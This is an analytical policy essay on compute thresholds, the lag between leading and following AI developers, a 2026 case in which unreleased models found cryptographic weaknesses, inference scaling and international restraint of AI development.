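*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) suggests a threshold that adjusts automatically because it is set at a percentile of the models released that year. If developers released 200 models and the rule covered the top 5%, it would apply to ten, however much compute they used. Developers need to know before training whether a rule will apply, so a regulator would probably have to use the previous year's models. The threshold would rise as frontier models used more compute, so it too would stop covering new models that only matched older capabilities.

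### Time to prepare

Pilz and colleagues base much of their case for overseeing the largest developers on what they call the "critical period", the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to people who would misuse it. If those developers test their models and tell the government what they find, officials and companies can use this time to repair weak systems or restrict the materials an attacker would need. Defenders can also use the leaders' models, which should still be better than the followers'.

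The lag is only the upper limit on this time:

time to prepare = lag − time taken to notice − time taken to report

If followers are six months behind and a developer takes four months to realise what its model can do, defenders have at most two months to prepare before followers catch up, or no time if the developer has published the weights.

The argument also depends on defenders being able to use the time well. Pilz and colleagues warn that some capabilities favour the attacker, and that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

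### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

Cryptography recently provided a test of this argument. When a browser connects to a bank, the two use public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key. This is safe only while certain mathematical problems, such as factoring a huge number, are too hard to solve in practice. Post-quantum standards use different problems, which cryptographers expect to be too hard even for a quantum computer.

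Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They found the weaknesses "in recent months" while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the US government. Both companies are bringing forward their switch to post-quantum standards by several years, to the first half of 2027, and will switch critical systems earlier.

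On 2 December, the National Security Agency called for national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography immediately (Ma, *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, 2026). The same day, eight large technology companies urged everyone else to do the same as soon as possible, but their statement sets no shared deadline (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026).

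So far this fits the argument well. Two of the largest users of compute found the problem, apparently before anyone who would misuse it, and told the government before releasing the models. But they mention no legal duty to report or compute threshold in their statement, so the case is better evidence for talking to the leading developers than for any particular threshold. Two companies also found weaknesses independently within months of each other, which suggests that a third could do so soon.

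In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described how Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and attack a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders* reported that more than 300 mathematical results from an internal OpenAI model had worried leading cryptographers.

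How much time the companies have depends on which lag applies. Raschka, prompted by the NSA's announcement, compared models on a general index and found the best open one 93 days behind. Epoch AI put open models six to seven months behind in cyber skills. Neither measured the ability to find flaws in cryptography.

Both figures also count from the release of a public model, but the companies used unreleased ones, so followers are further behind than the figures imply. The table shows when an open model would gain the ability, depending on when a public closed model first has it.

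| Public closed model has the ability | Open model if the lag is three months | Open model if the lag is six and a half months |
|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | March 2027 | June 2027 |
| February 2027 | May 2027 | August 2027 |
| April 2027 | July 2027 | October 2027 |

If the companies finish at the end of June, they will be too late in the March and May cases and comfortably early in the August and October ones. In the other two, they will finish at about the time the open model arrives. Their schedule is reasonable if their unreleased models are well ahead of public ones or if the cyber lag is the better guide, but it leaves little room for delay.

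The actual dates could be earlier or later. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with such attacks, which should slow followers down. But rivals now know that there is something to find, and they may have unreleased models of their own. Outsiders can't work out how much of the lead has already gone, because the companies haven't published the exact dates of their discoveries.

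Chinese models are already used for related work. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026), researchers in Finland and China credited them with helping to find 63 weaknesses, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers. This makes a lead of several years hard to believe, though it doesn't show whether the models could repeat what the American companies did.

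Other organisations have a harder problem than Anthropic and OpenAI. Parekh (2026), in *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door*, notes that governments' deadlines for the switch run to 2035. If an open model could exploit the weaknesses by late 2027, organisations that waited until 2035 could be exposed for more than seven years.

Some of the damage may also be impossible to undo, because switching to quantum-resistant encryption in 2027 does not protect messages that an adversary recorded in 2025. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, reports the NSA's warnings that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

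The weaknesses may turn out to be minor. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, points out that neither the companies nor the government has said which standards the weaknesses affect, or whether they break those standards or only weaken them somewhat. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and was more alarmed, telling organisations to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two main older cryptographic methods, could be at risk.

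Defenders were also lucky that the first post-quantum standards came out in 2024. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote, in a comment that Willison (2026) republished in July, that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, since the world was already replacing its old ones. Six months is enough to speed up a switch that engineers have been planning for years, but probably not enough to invent, test and install a replacement from nothing.

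Publishing a security fix can use up defenders' head start. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but hadn't yet sent them to users. Defenders who rely on a head start therefore need to deliver a fix to users soon after publishing it.

### Does training compute measure risk?

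In a 2024 essay, Hooker disputes the basis for compute thresholds. She argues that the link between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, partly because small new models often beat much larger old ones. She also argues that nobody justified choosing 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number. Researchers are also bad at predicting which abilities will appear at which scale, so legislators can't know whether they have set the threshold correctly.

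She adds that larger models carry some extra risks, such as memorising private data, but that these risks appear in models far below the thresholds. When she wrote, no model in public use reached the American threshold of the time, so the rule did not cover the harms of existing models, only future harms that might never appear. The laws also left it unclear which operations a developer had to count.

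Hooker would replace the single number with an index that combines several measures of a model. Cohere For AI's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a guide for policymakers based on her essay, likewise recommends clearer rules for counting compute and the use of other tests alongside it.

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude measure of risk but think Hooker misjudges what thresholds are for. They want to use compute thresholds only as a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. A regulator can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, and check the estimate with the cloud company. They would then base the developer's required precautions on tests of the model. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also argues that compute alone shouldn't determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

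The more weakly compute predicts risk, the lighter the duties that a government can justify based on compute alone. If a threshold covers 20 models and only two are dangerous, a duty to test and report takes some time and money from the developers of the other 18, whereas a ban would stop 18 harmless projects.

The evidence since 2024 favours Hooker on old capabilities and Heim and Koessler on new ones. Mertens and colleagues found that better methods mattered most at lower scores, while compute explained most of the performance at the frontier. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the leading model, predicted that new risks would probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. The cryptography case is consistent with that, at least for the companies.

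Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. This part of their advice is outdated. Developers now use much more compute to train models to reason, so a count that leaves it out could miss a large share of the total. The AI Act's introductory text is safer because it includes later training and the production of synthetic data.

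### When the compute goes into running the model

Thresholds on training also miss what a model gains from extra compute when it answers. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rule of thumb in which each tenfold increase in this compute is worth 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training:

effective powers of ten = powers of ten in pre-training + 0.7 × powers of ten in extra running compute

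A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual compute would then perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4), or about 6 × 10²⁶, operations. That is above the thresholds in Europe and the three states, although the model's actual training compute is below both.

Ord acknowledges that the rule has limits. Many methods stop improving after a certain amount of extra compute, and the gains are largest on problems whose answers a computer can check. Some dangerous tasks are of that kind. For example, a person looking for a weakness in a cipher needs only one good answer and can check whether it works, so it may be worth using an enormous amount of compute on a single question.

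Ord also sees advantages for oversight. If a model needs 100 times as much compute for each answer, its developer can run only 1% as many copies on the same chips, so the model's initial effects are smaller. Stolen or downloaded weights are less useful to someone who can't afford to run them. Large-scale use would still need many chips, which cloud companies could report. But those chips could be spread over many smaller sites, making satellite images less useful.

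He worries more about companies that use this compute inside the lab. A developer can let a model think for a long time, train a new model to give the same answers quickly, and repeat. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way. Within three days it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Nobody knows how far the method will take language models, but a company using it could move well ahead of its public models without outsiders noticing.

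Ord reads the AI Act's threshold as leading to oversight only when a company deploys a model in the EU. He therefore recommends making developers disclose what their best models can do and what they plan next. The cryptography case strengthens his argument, because the models that found the weaknesses had not been released and the government learned of them only because the companies chose to tell it.

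*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a growing view among researchers that training thresholds are still a useful first screen but aren't enough on their own. It sorts possible controls on how models are run into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and rates how close each is to being ready. These controls intrude more on customers' activity than counting training operations does, so they pose a greater risk to privacy.

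### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett of MIRI asks in *The Closing Window* whether governments could still restrain AI if they later decided they had to. He imagines an international agreement that bans training runs above a certain size and moves large groups of chips into monitored data centres. He lists 15 developments that could make such an agreement impractical, and rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible. The last group includes continued progress in methods and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

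His argument depends on the difference between training and running a model. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. A government that wants to prevent training has to watch a limited number of large sites, but once the model exists, the government has to watch every small cluster that could run a copy. Deleting the model doesn't solve this, because the weights fit in about a terabyte and no government can prove to another that it has destroyed every copy.

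Barnett thinks that unless governments also restricted research, better methods would undermine even a strict agreement, probably within months. The threshold arithmetic supports him, because the largest permitted training run would have to keep shrinking as methods improved. Restricting research would be far more intrusive than counting chips, because officials would have to keep track of what individual scientists were working on.

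Other parts of his list look less urgent. Ownership of chips has become more concentrated, and he agrees that tracking new chips is much easier than finding old ones. But he worries that even a small share of a fast-growing total could be enough for a large secret run. He also admits that nobody knows where the point of no return is, so he recommends acting early. Whether that seems worth the burden depends on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is, and MIRI, his employer, has long argued that it is likely.

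Several of his recommendations make sense even without a plan to stop AI development. He wants developers to report incidents, their chip stocks and their models' capabilities, and he wants protection for employees who speak out. Governments could add outside audits, staff interviews and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants.

### Rules for companies, and better defences

These proposals apply to companies instead of single models, which answers several of the objections. The final training runs of released models used only a small part of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so a rule about those runs misses most of that compute. A rule about the company can also cover trial runs, unreleased models and the compute it uses to run them. It also doesn't matter much if a new model takes less training compute than the last, as GPT-5 did, because the same company made both.

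A rule that applies to companies still needs a test for which ones it covers. Yearly spending on research compute is a better test than revenue, because a revenue test misses well-funded start-ups with few customers. On Denain and Wu's figures, a threshold of $100 million would include OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, while a threshold of $1 billion would include only OpenAI. New York's lawmakers replaced a narrower spending test with a revenue test.

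No such rule would cover Larkfield, whose 5 × 10²⁴ operations would cost about $8 million at DeepSeek's prices. Lowering the threshold far enough to include it would also cover a huge number of harmless projects. For capabilities that small companies can afford, governments have to rely mainly on ordinary law and on making attacks less harmful.

Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling some laboratory equipment, so that someone with dangerous knowledge still can't make a pathogen. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the aim in cryptography as agility, meaning that a system's owners can replace an algorithm when it fails. These defences work no matter who has the dangerous model or how much compute it took.

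Defence takes time and money, and the organisations that most need it often have little of either. In August 2026, over 100 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that hospitals, water plants and others had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell security products or the models defenders would use, but the lag figures support their urgency. Automatic defences can protect privacy, but they can also threaten it because they may need access to private networks and messages.

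### When concentration is itself the danger

Some critics don't want safety to depend on a few companies. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, which summarises the paper by Sastry and colleagues, calls compute governance "a double-edged sword" that can also infringe civil liberties, preserve existing power structures and entrench authoritarian regimes. A government that can cut off a dangerous developer's access to chips can also cut off a newspaper's or an opposition party's.

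The cryptography case shows why this worries people. Two companies and the US government know of weaknesses in systems that the whole world uses. The NSA protects American communications, but it also spies on foreign ones, so other countries can't be sure how it will use the knowledge. *The New Crypto Wars* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) argues for faster defence and accountable institutions instead of "a permanent monopoly over discovery".

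Anthropic and OpenAI have opposed limits on this kind of research, pointing out that American labs aren't the only ones doing it. They have a commercial interest in that position, but the short lag supports it. A restriction on American companies would shorten defenders' head start and wouldn't stop researchers elsewhere.

The sharpest conflict is over whether governments should protect concentration. Barnett calls the narrow chip supply chain an asset to preserve, and would limit direct chip sales to small buyers so that they rent from large cloud companies. A policy that makes chips easier to track could therefore also make the largest cloud companies harder to compete with. Competition authorities warned about this kind of control over inputs in 2024.

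Governments can use the existing concentration without trying to preserve it. If fifty cloud companies shared the market instead of a handful, collecting reports on their largest customers would take more staff, but it would still work. Controls built into chips depend much more on there being few chipmakers.
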